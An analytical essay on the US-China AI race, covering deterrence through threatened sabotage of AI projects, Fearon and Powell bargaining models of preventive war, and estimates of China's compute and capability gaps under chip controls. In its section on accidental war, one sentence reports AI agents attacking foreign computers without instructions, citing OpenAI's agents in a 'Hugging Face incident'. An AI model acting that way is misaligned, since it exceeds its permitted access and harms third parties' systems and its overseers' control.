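Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to interfere with each other's AI projects, and they think the prospect of interference could keep the peace. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will try to disable the project, first by covert sabotage and in the extreme case by openly attacking data centres. Because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very expensive, they argue, a government that understood this would not make the attempt.

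Hendrycks and colleagues also favour strict controls on chips, even though they see danger in rivals falling behind. They argue that the two policies have different targets. The threat of sabotage restrains what superpowers intend to do. Terrorists and small hostile states are less predictable, so governments should limit what they are able to do, mainly by knowing where every advanced chip is. Hendrycks and colleagues would like China to guard its own chips for the same reason, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its uranium.

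In practice, the controls they describe seem to restrict China, a superpower, as well as terrorists, so this division is not a clean one. Their example of a violation is a company in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then ships them illegally to China, and they criticise people who would sell chips to any buyer, "including adversaries". They also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

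Perhaps the two views are compatible if the controls work well enough to open a moderate gap, but one too small to look like a bid for domination. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how large a gap would be too large, which matters because Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months that is still growing.

Their paper does describe a route to a settlement that doesn't require a long lead. A country that can disable its rival's project can demand inspections in return for leaving it alone. The rival has a reason to agree, because inspections would let it show that its data centres posed no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the two sides could eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. Under this arrangement, China gets a say because it can disable its rival's project, whether or not it is behind.

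The threat may not work as well as they assume. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. In the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND observes that threats of retaliation will not easily deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, which limits both the danger and the deterrent effect.

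### What a lead can do against a nuclear power

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that either country has as much to fear from the other's AI as this debate suggests. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he writes that before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces and economy relative to its enemy's. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it, because it could destroy cities in return. Fearon thinks AI will not change this.

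To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let one country destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons at once, or block nearly every weapon the other launched. The first would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, through thousands of steps that no one could rehearse together. The second fails if the launching country has enough decoys or finds another way to deliver its weapons. Fearon expects fear of a first strike to push countries into costly and sometimes dangerous changes to their nuclear forces, but the country without the best AI would still have many ways to keep its deterrent.

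Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would bring only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed country, which could answer threats on matters it cared about by raising the risk of nuclear war. The United States has an enormous advantage over North Korea in weapons and wealth but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack to prevent an American lead, but also less reason to give way to one. His conclusion also casts doubt on Anthropic's expectation of "significant leverage" from a lead in AI. China trades far more than North Korea does and has more to gain from a deal, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does suggest that the leverage would have to come more from what the United States offers than from what it threatens.

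Fearon's reassurance applies better to the Chinese mainland than to Taiwan. He accepts that AI could help a country take or defend territory outside its rival's vital interests, and he guesses it would help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. If Chinese generals agree, they will expect an invasion to become harder as American AI improves, which will give them a military reason to act soon in addition to the one about chips.

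### What leaders believe

Mueller's chapter is about the gap between what AI can do and what leaders think it can do. The volume's editors write in their summary of it that, even if Fearon is right, the fear that a rival is about to gain such a power "could motivate preventive action". A Chinese leader could therefore start a war over American AI even if mistaken about what it can do.

Mueller argues that the race will end in an attack only if leaders become more interested in using force and decide that it is better than the alternatives. Deterrence is meant to influence that decision, but a long American lead can weaken deterrence. The threat to damage China's AI industry in return for an attack on America's would ordinarily be serious. But Mueller notes that a country losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own industry in order to damage its rival's more valuable one. The further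 behind China is, the less it loses in such an exchange. He also warns that desperate governments have started disastrous wars when the status quo looked worse to them, as Japan did in 1941.

He does not assume that China would want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then learn from them, partly by spying, and put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Leaders who thought this way would be in no hurry to attack, or perhaps to sign an agreement.

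Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They think that the United States could lose an AI race, that the race could lead to war, and that both countries could lose control of the AI they build. They give several reasons to doubt that war would happen. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and stopping a rival's programme might not be feasible. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attacks in the AI race, they also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a country might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. Mueller cites the same working paper on the opposite case, in which a country that had already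 built AGI might be tempted to attack others to keep its advantage.

One of these reasons for calm may not last. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely while people treat superintelligence as science fiction, but the compelling evidence of danger that Amodei thought might change China's mind would also end that. If Chinese leaders became convinced that AI was about to transform the balance of power, they would have more reason both to negotiate and to attack.

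This also matters for the plan to use a lead as time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead, "cash in" parts of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Amodei's version of the plan depends on the same assumption. Even if war is unlikely, a plan that relies on a long lead has to weigh that risk, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic does.

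### Lowering the risk while keeping the lead

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protect the AI industry so that an attack would fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive to it. The advantage of protection is that nobody has to believe a promise or a threat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy based on protection, in which the United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. If American AI could survive the loss of any one supplier or site, China would gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less reason to panic if its lead shrank.

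This could reduce the preventive incentive without any change to the chip controls. It would do little for a settlement, however, because a better-protected American lead would still leave China unsure of American intentions and unwilling to agree to second place. Making peace more attractive could help with all three problems, but Mueller considers it an ambitious hope with China at present. The volume's editors give technology-sharing agreements as an example. The chip controls exist to prevent that kind of sharing, so a government that chose this approach would have to loosen them, or at least say when it would.

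## A worked model of when a wider gap brings agreement, delay or conflict

Anthropic expects China to concede as the American lead grows, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to try to stop the Americans. A model from political science describes how a country behaves when its position is getting worse. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) set it out, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) extended it. The model is the courtyard dispute with more of the arithmetic filled in. The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China.

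### A steady gap

Suppose the leader and the rival are dividing something worth 1 unit a year, such as the right to set the rules for AI. Each side values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, a discount factor (d) of 0.9, so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, the leader wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything from then on. Each side loses a one-time amount c by fighting.

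If p is 0.6 and c is 1, fighting is worth 5 to the leader (60% of 10, minus 1) and 3 to the rival (40% of 10, minus 1). The leader should accept any permanent share above 0.5 a year, and the rival any above 0.3, so both prefer a deal to fighting when the leader's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, the bargaining range runs from p − (1 − d)c to p + (1 − d)c.

Now suppose the leader has a bigger lead in AI, which gives it a 70% chance of winning. The range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8. The leader gets better terms, and the rival has no more reason to fight than before, because it would also do worse in a war. This is the simplest form of Anthropic's argument about leverage, and the logic is sound. But it assumes that a lead in AI makes the leader more likely to win a conflict, which Fearon, in his later chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts when both sides have nuclear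 weapons.

### A gap that changes

Suppose instead that both sides know p will change next year and then stay the same, and that neither can commit to a future split. Fearon assumes that the side gaining strength sets the terms each year and takes as much as it can without provoking a fight.

If the leader's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, perhaps because the rival's chip industry is catching up, the leader does better to fight. Fighting this year is still worth 5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most all of this year's benefit, worth 1, and then 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 today, for a total of 2.8.

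If p stays at 0.6, neither side gains by fighting.

If p is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.85, the rival does better to fight, because fighting is worth 3 to it and peace is worth at most 1.45. The leader can offer the rival all of this year's benefit, worth 1, but from next year on the leader will leave it only 0.05 a year, worth 0.45 today.

In Fearon's general condition, the rival fights when d·p2 − p1 is greater than (1 − d)²c, where p1 is the value of p this year and p2 is its value from next year. When p rises from 0.6 to 0.85, the left side is 0.165 and the right side is 0.01, so the rival fights. The same condition applies to a declining leader if 1 − p replaces p.

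The expected change in the gap therefore matters as well as its size. A constant p of 0.7 was harmless. But if p is 0.6 today and will be 0.7 next year, the rival can get at most 2.8 by waiting, so it would rather fight now, which gives it 3. With these numbers, the rival will accept a rise in p from 0.6 to just under 0.68.

The rival would hold back if war cost it enough. The worst peace it could face is worth 1, all of this year's benefit and nothing afterwards. Fighting is worth 4 − c, so the rival fights only if c is below 3, out of a stake worth 10. Taken literally, Fearon's condition implies that a rival facing a p of 0.85 would fight even if war cost it 16, because the formula allows its future share to fall below zero. A nuclear war over AI would surely cost the rival more than 3, but a cyberattack or a ban on mineral exports might cost much less.

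Fearon also points out that the weaker side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain much harder. Similarly, China could believe that the United States will never attack it and still have a reason to act against American AI.

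The two sides in this model also understand each other's motives perfectly, so American officials could not solve this problem by convincing China that they meant well.

### What the leader leaves for its rival

Whether the rival fights depends heavily on Fearon's assumption that the stronger side takes all it can. Suppose p rises to 0.85. The leader could then get 7.5 by fighting, so it would settle for 0.75 a year. If it took only that much, the rival would get 0.25 a year from next year and 3.25 in total, slightly more than it could get by fighting now. Powell's general test for when bargaining must break down assumes that the stronger side takes only the least it would accept.

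The table shows both assumptions for several changes, starting from a p of 0.6 with c at 1.

| p from next year | Side losing ground | Value to it of fighting now | Most it can get in peace if the other side takes all it can | Most it can get in peace if the other side takes only its war value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Leader | 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | Leader | 5 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | Rival | 3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
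| 0.85 | Rival | 3 | 1.45 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | Rival | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

When p changes to 0.3 or 0.9, the side losing ground prefers to fight no matter what the other side would do. For the changes in between, its choice depends on whether it expects the other side to hold back. At 0.85, to avoid a fight, the leader would have to convince the rival that it will leave the rival about 0.23 a year when it could get away with leaving 0.05.

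*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how the United States could make such a promise credible. It concludes that this would be hard, though perhaps possible, if rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. It would be much easier if they were unsure.

The model gives the same result. Suppose the rival thinks p might rise to 0.85 but might also stay at 0.6. It then prefers waiting to fighting unless it puts the chance of the rise above about 31%, even if it expects the leader to take all it can. Some reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a fight, and confident American predictions of a decisive lead could help cause one.

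The leader could also limit its own strength. If p is going to rise to 0.85 and the rival fights to prevent it, the leader gets 5. If the leader could somehow hold p to 0.67, the rival would accept a deal worth 3, and the leader would get the other 7. Fearon notes that European powers used to expect a state that gained territory to let others make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. Selling chips to China could work as compensation of this kind. Renting them would work less well, because a stronger United States could end the rental.

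The two sides can also avoid a fight if the gap grows slowly. Suppose p rises by 0.05 a year, taking five years to get from 0.6 to 0.85. The rival never prefers to fight, but the leader has to make big concessions at first. It can take only 0.25 this year, rising by 0.05 a year to 0.45 in the fifth year, and then 0.95 in the sixth. The arrangement is worth 3 to the rival, the same as fighting today. It is worth 7 to the leader, the same as if p stayed at 0.6 for ever and the leader took 0.7 every year.

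So as long as the rival can fight, the leader gains nothing overall from the expectation that its lead will grow, because the terms it can get depend on how strong it is today. The growth only delays its gains, and it has to give up more in the meantime. This is awkward for Anthropic, which wants a lead that is still growing in 2028.

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of conflict, including wars, coups and long civil wars. If both sides are very patient and war would permanently destroy a tenth of the stake, the shift between bargaining rounds must exceed about 0.11 to make war certain. That threshold rises to 0.5 if war would destroy a third of the stake, and no shift is large enough if it would destroy half. Ordinary progress in AI may be slow enough for diplomats to keep up. But if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the balance could change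 a great deal between one summit and the next.

### Controls that hold the gap still

Chip controls could prevent a war if the gap would otherwise close quickly. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that governments can use sanctions to smooth a shift in power that would otherwise lead one side to attack. In the worked model, suppose that without controls p would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the leader would fight. If controls keep next year's p between about 0.55 and 0.67, neither side prefers to fight. The leader still fights if controls are too weak and p falls to 0.5, and the rival fights if they are so strong that p rises to 0.85.

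McCormack and Pascoe's own model has a similar dilemma, according to the summary in Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*. In the model, sanctions hurt both countries' economies and shift military power towards the country that imposes them. Sanctions that are too weak don't stop the target from growing stronger, while overly severe ones may lead it to arm quickly or attack before they take effect. Moderate sanctions sharply reduce the chance of war.

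The target's chance to act early is a particular problem with chip controls, which take years to have their full effect because the chips and machines China already has keep working.

One of McCormack and Pascoe's cases is Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran depended on Western weapons and spare parts, and when the supply stopped, it had to use poor substitutes. According to the Digest, only 12 of its 500 helicopters were working by the end of the war. China's chipmakers depend on foreign machines in a somewhat similar way, but China has a large chip industry and spends heavily on it, while Iran had no prospect of building its own helicopter industry in time. Iran was also already at war, so the case is better evidence that sanctions can weaken an army than that they can keep the peace.

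McCormack and Pascoe argue that sanctions should be compared with what would have happened without them, not with how things stood when they began. If China narrows the gap in AI despite the controls, they may still have worked, because it might have narrowed the gap faster without them. This is the right comparison, but it makes failed controls easy to excuse unless someone can estimate how fast China would have advanced without them.

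Keeping the gap constant also has yearly costs for the leader, including lost chip sales and the effort of catching smugglers. Powell notes that a country may prefer to fight if war would cost less than deterring an opponent forever. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In the worked model, a leader that gets its best steady share of 0.7 would rather fight if keeping p at 0.6 cost it more than 0.2 a year. The chip controls probably cost far less than that.

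Controls can also leave the rival with less to lose from a war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, estimate that when Ukraine reduced its trade with Russia after 2014, Ukraine had less to lose economically from a war, but war also became more likely. Suppose the rival would lose 3.5 from a war because it depends on the leader's chips. It would accept a p of 0.85 without fighting. If controls cut that trade and its loss from a war fell to 2, it would fight at the same p. The worry about Taiwan's weakened silicon shield is an example.

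### When neither side will fight

Many people think a war over AI is very unlikely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If neither side will fight, a widening gap can't provoke a preventive attack, but the rival can still refuse to sign an agreement and wait for better terms.

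Suppose the rival gets 0.3 a year while it is behind and 0.5 a year once it has caught up, which takes T years. It will accept a lasting deal only if it gets at least 0.3 + 0.2·d^T a year, where d is its yearly discount factor, here 0.9. That minimum is 0.46 if it expects to catch up in 2 years and 0.37 if it expects to take 10. A longer catch-up time therefore gives the leader better terms, as Anthropic claims, and without the risk of war.

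The rival's demand depends on how long it expects to take to catch up. If controls lengthened China's catch-up time from 2 years to 10, but Chinese leaders still thought it was 2, they would keep asking for 0.46. If they thought the controls had made their own chip industry grow faster, they might ask for more than before. The evidence on how long China would actually need is disputed.

So far a deal only divides the same total differently, so neither side has much reason to sign one rather than wait. To give them a reason, the deal has to create something, such as a lower risk of an AI disaster. Suppose the lower risk is worth 0.03 a year to each side. If both expect the rival to catch up in 10 years, they can agree on any share for the rival between 0.34 and 0.40. If both expect it to take 2 years, the range is 0.43 to 0.49. But if the leader expects 10 years and the rival expects 2, the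 leader offers at most 0.40 and the rival asks for at least 0.43. They fail to agree even though a deal would make both better off.

The disagreement about time would matter less if both sides were more afraid of AI. If avoiding a disaster were worth 0.05 a year to each of them, the leader would offer up to 0.42 and the rival would accept as little as 0.41, so a deal would be just possible.

Fearon explains why this kind of disagreement is hard to resolve by talking. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had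 improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder, so Japan attacked.

China is in a similar position with chips, because it knows more than the United States does about how well its own factories work. If Chinese officials say the controls are futile, American officials can dismiss this as bluster. If they proved it by showing how the factories manage without the newest foreign machines, they would reveal which parts and materials the United States should restrict next. So the American government might keep overestimating how long China needs to catch up, and China might keep refusing its offers, until Chinese chips were good enough to show that the estimate was wrong.

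### Keeping a settlement once it is signed

A compute gap could also help by making cheating harder. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement in which the leader and a rival both pause their most advanced AI development. Either could break the agreement by secretly continuing, so it holds only if the other side has time to notice and respond.

In Gan's example, the rival is six months behind the leader. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to learn, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

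This argument for chip controls is better than the leverage argument in at least one respect, because it works even if China doesn't believe it. A leader that knows it has a year to react can sign an agreement it would otherwise think too risky.

The advantage shrinks over time. Both sides keep buying chips during the pause, so a secret project could advance faster. After two years, the rival in Gan's example needs less than six months to catch up. After month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, so the agreement stops being workable. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. These figures depend on payoffs and costs that Gan assumes. Gan also assumes, rather than derives, that the rival would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, a figure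 China would want to know before signing any agreement.

Some settlements would also themselves change the balance of power. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 that Finland give up some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A limit on China's compute would be a concession of this type, because it would leave China weaker in the next negotiation.

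Powell's analysis suggests that the two sides can get round this and keep bargaining if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The danger is a single concession that changes it a lot, by more than about 0.11 if war would destroy a tenth of the stake. So a limit on compute might be easier to agree on if it came into force in stages than if it applied fully from the first day.

### Sabotage without a change in the gap

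Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a different kind of model and reaches a gloomier conclusion about the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

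In this made-up example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other's AI, and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore gets 1 more by choosing sabotage, whatever it expects the other to do.

Root's result holds without a change in the gap, whereas in Fearon's model a steady gap brings peace. Large advantages from striking first could explain the difference. Suppose the leader wins 75% of the time if it attacks first but only 45% if the rival does. Attacking first is then worth 6.5 to the leader and 4.5 to the rival. Together that is 11, more than the total of 10, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare and that European leaders did not reason this way even in 1914. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a bargain and makes other problems harder to solve.

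Root then adds very powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually punish cheating. One possible explanation is that a player who loses badly enough may not get another turn. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, who can't learn trust by trial and error because the first error is fatal.

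*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, the fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking, and the more destructive the war would be, the more a country would have to gain to risk it. But if a country that reaches AGI dominates its rival completely, the rival can't retaliate later. If the leader instead loses control of its AGI, the rival suffers the disaster too, so waiting is bad for the rival either way. Much of this argument depends on the assumption that AGI would bring complete domination, which Fearon doubts.

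Root does find that cooperation can become worthwhile if the model includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. Suppose that, in the example, any sabotage makes an AI disaster more likely, which lowers each country's payoff by 2. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But if it expects its rival to sabotage, it should still do the same, because it would get −1 instead of −2. So each country wants to cooperate only if it is confident that the other will.

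*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind, and argues that checking compliance could sustain cooperation. Inspections would be enough because neither side would want to cheat on a partner that was complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would still be tempted. Whether the two governments take the shared dangers of AI seriously could therefore matter more than which of them is ahead.

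### What the models leave out

Fearon and Powell mostly assume that each country acts as one rational person who knows how strong both sides are. A Chinese leader might misjudge the gap by years, or dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to do. Fearon doubts that leaders correct their estimates as quickly as the theory suggests. A rational leader who saw an opponent refuse to back down should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than expected, but Fearon did not know of one clear case of a leader doing so in any international crisis.

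Leaders also have domestic reasons to fight, which Powell illustrates with a simple model. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the stake. It should accept any deal that gives it at least 54% of the stake, and its opponent would concede up to 64%, so a deal should be easy. But suppose the ruling faction gets 80% of the country's share if it stays in power and 20% if it loses power. It has an even chance of staying in power if it makes a deal, and a 90% chance if it wins a war. The faction would then need about 80% of the stake to prefer a deal, which is more than the opponent would concede. It would take the country to war even though the country as a whole would be better off settling.

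None of these models includes accidental war. A cyberattack meant for one data centre might spread to a power grid, or AI agents might attack foreign computers without instructions, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. If either happened while China's leaders already feared a widening gap, they would have little time to find out whether it was an accident.

Chance may also matter in crises that leaders do understand. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but don't guarantee it, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. War could therefore break out when the gap is steady and be avoided when it widens quickly.

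The models also have only two players, but the Netherlands and Japan can decide how strictly to control exports of chipmaking machines, and American companies can lobby for looser rules. China may therefore expect the controls to weaken even if the American president wants to keep them, and so expect to catch up sooner when it decides what terms to accept.

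## How much lead the controls add

People often mean different things by China's lag in AI. The compute gap is the difference in the computing capacity each country makes or can use. The capability gap is the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. The controls cause only part of either gap, because Nvidia already dominated the market for AI chips, including China's, before October 2022.

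In 2026 Huawei was on course to make about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, while the best Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. By a rough estimate, the controls have added only about a month to the American lead in capability so far, and would add another two or three months if nobody smuggled or rented chips.

### The gap in compute

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Huawei would make 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published after the H200 announcement of December 2025. McGuire multiplied the power of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. Anthropic doesn't mention that the figures are his high case, which assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.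 His median case halves those numbers and gives a wider gap, with Huawei making under 3% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

A 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is close to the high case. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, that amounts to 880,000 "H100 equivalents" for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.) Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

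About a third of Huawei's 1.5 million chips need high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024 or smuggled in later. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China can use much more compute than Huawei makes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has made, bought legally, smuggled in and rented abroad, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was roughly 14% of the world's total of about 20 million. A companion ChinaTalk piece estimated how much compute China's AI companies seemed to need and got almost the same answer, though its author says it involved more guesswork.

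### The gap in capability

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

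Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly corresponds to comparing China with the United States. They could overstate China's lag because, according to Anthropic, some Chinese companies now keep their best models private. They could also understate it, because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag is about seven months on a less common test that asks models to reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

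The gap may also be wider on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

Even so, the two countries are much closer in capability than in compute, and each side of the debate can use this to support its case. Supporters of the controls say that China keeps up by getting round them, so the lead would grow if the United States closed the loopholes. Critics say that Chinese companies have learned to manage with less compute, so the controls add little to the lead and closing loopholes would not add much more.

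### Four ways around the controls

Smugglers have probably supplied a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents that, according to indictments and journalists, went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. It adjusts this to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade and allowing for false or exaggerated allegations. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gives about 700,000.

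Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates the total at 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in China. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on chips rented in Southeast Asia.

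The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this route. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, so they can't easily get round it by paying a foreign firm to do the training. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. A data centre could perhaps claim to be running one while doing something else.

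The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review. But WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had asked Congress for power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

The rule does less about smuggling. The new licences for five countries and a duty on sellers to check who a data centre's customers are should make some diversion harder, but a smuggler who lies about the customer is already breaking the law.

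Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, doesn't involve shipping chips, and the rule doesn't cover it. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all documented large distillation campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. He thinks the campaigns should be stopped, but that they can improve a model only so far and don't fully explain China's progress. Chinese companies have also published new methods that American researchers respect. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest cyber tasks. If so, distillation can keep a model close to the leader on ordinary tasks but not on the most dangerous ones.

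Licensed chip sales used to matter most, and they could again. In 2024, about a million Nvidia chips went to China legally, according to Epoch AI, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those chips would also provide more compute than ChinaTalk thinks China can use.

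The November rule does not stop licensed sales of the H200 to China, but few seem to be taking place. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) called successful shipments "highly uncertain", although there were reports that Beijing might relax its own restrictions on buying the chips. So Beijing has done at least as much as Washington to limit these sales.

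### Do the controls speed up China's own chips?

Critics of the controls usually argue that they push China to build the industry they are supposed to hold back. Chan thinks they slow Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. He writes that Beijing made self-sufficiency a priority after the restrictions on Huawei during Trump's first term and the controls of 2022 and 2023. Chinese AI companies that once bought Nvidia chips now help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve their hardware and software.

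Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips. It points to the Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund, which both began years before the controls. Chan himself traces China's chip ambitions to a 2014 plan to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030.

The earlier programme shows that China would be trying to replace foreign chips even without the controls, though perhaps not as hard. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market, so Chinese chipmakers had few customers despite government funding. The controls gave them customers by cutting off Nvidia's best chips.

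Market share overstates Chinese chipmakers' progress. Chinese firms supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. TrendForce expects them to have nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. But if Nvidia stopped selling in China, their share would rise without any increase in their production.

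Output is a better measure, and it is rising quickly. Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2024 and about 800,000 in 2025, and it is expected to make 1.5 million in 2026. But some of that growth depended on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Korea. Huawei's output after the foreign memory runs out will be better evidence of what Chinese industry can do.

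Analysts disagree about what will limit that output. Chan thinks it is the number of advanced processors that Chinese factories can make. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of those wafers went to Huawei's AI chips, they would be enough for tens of millions of processors a year, so Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit. It uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will increase its wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

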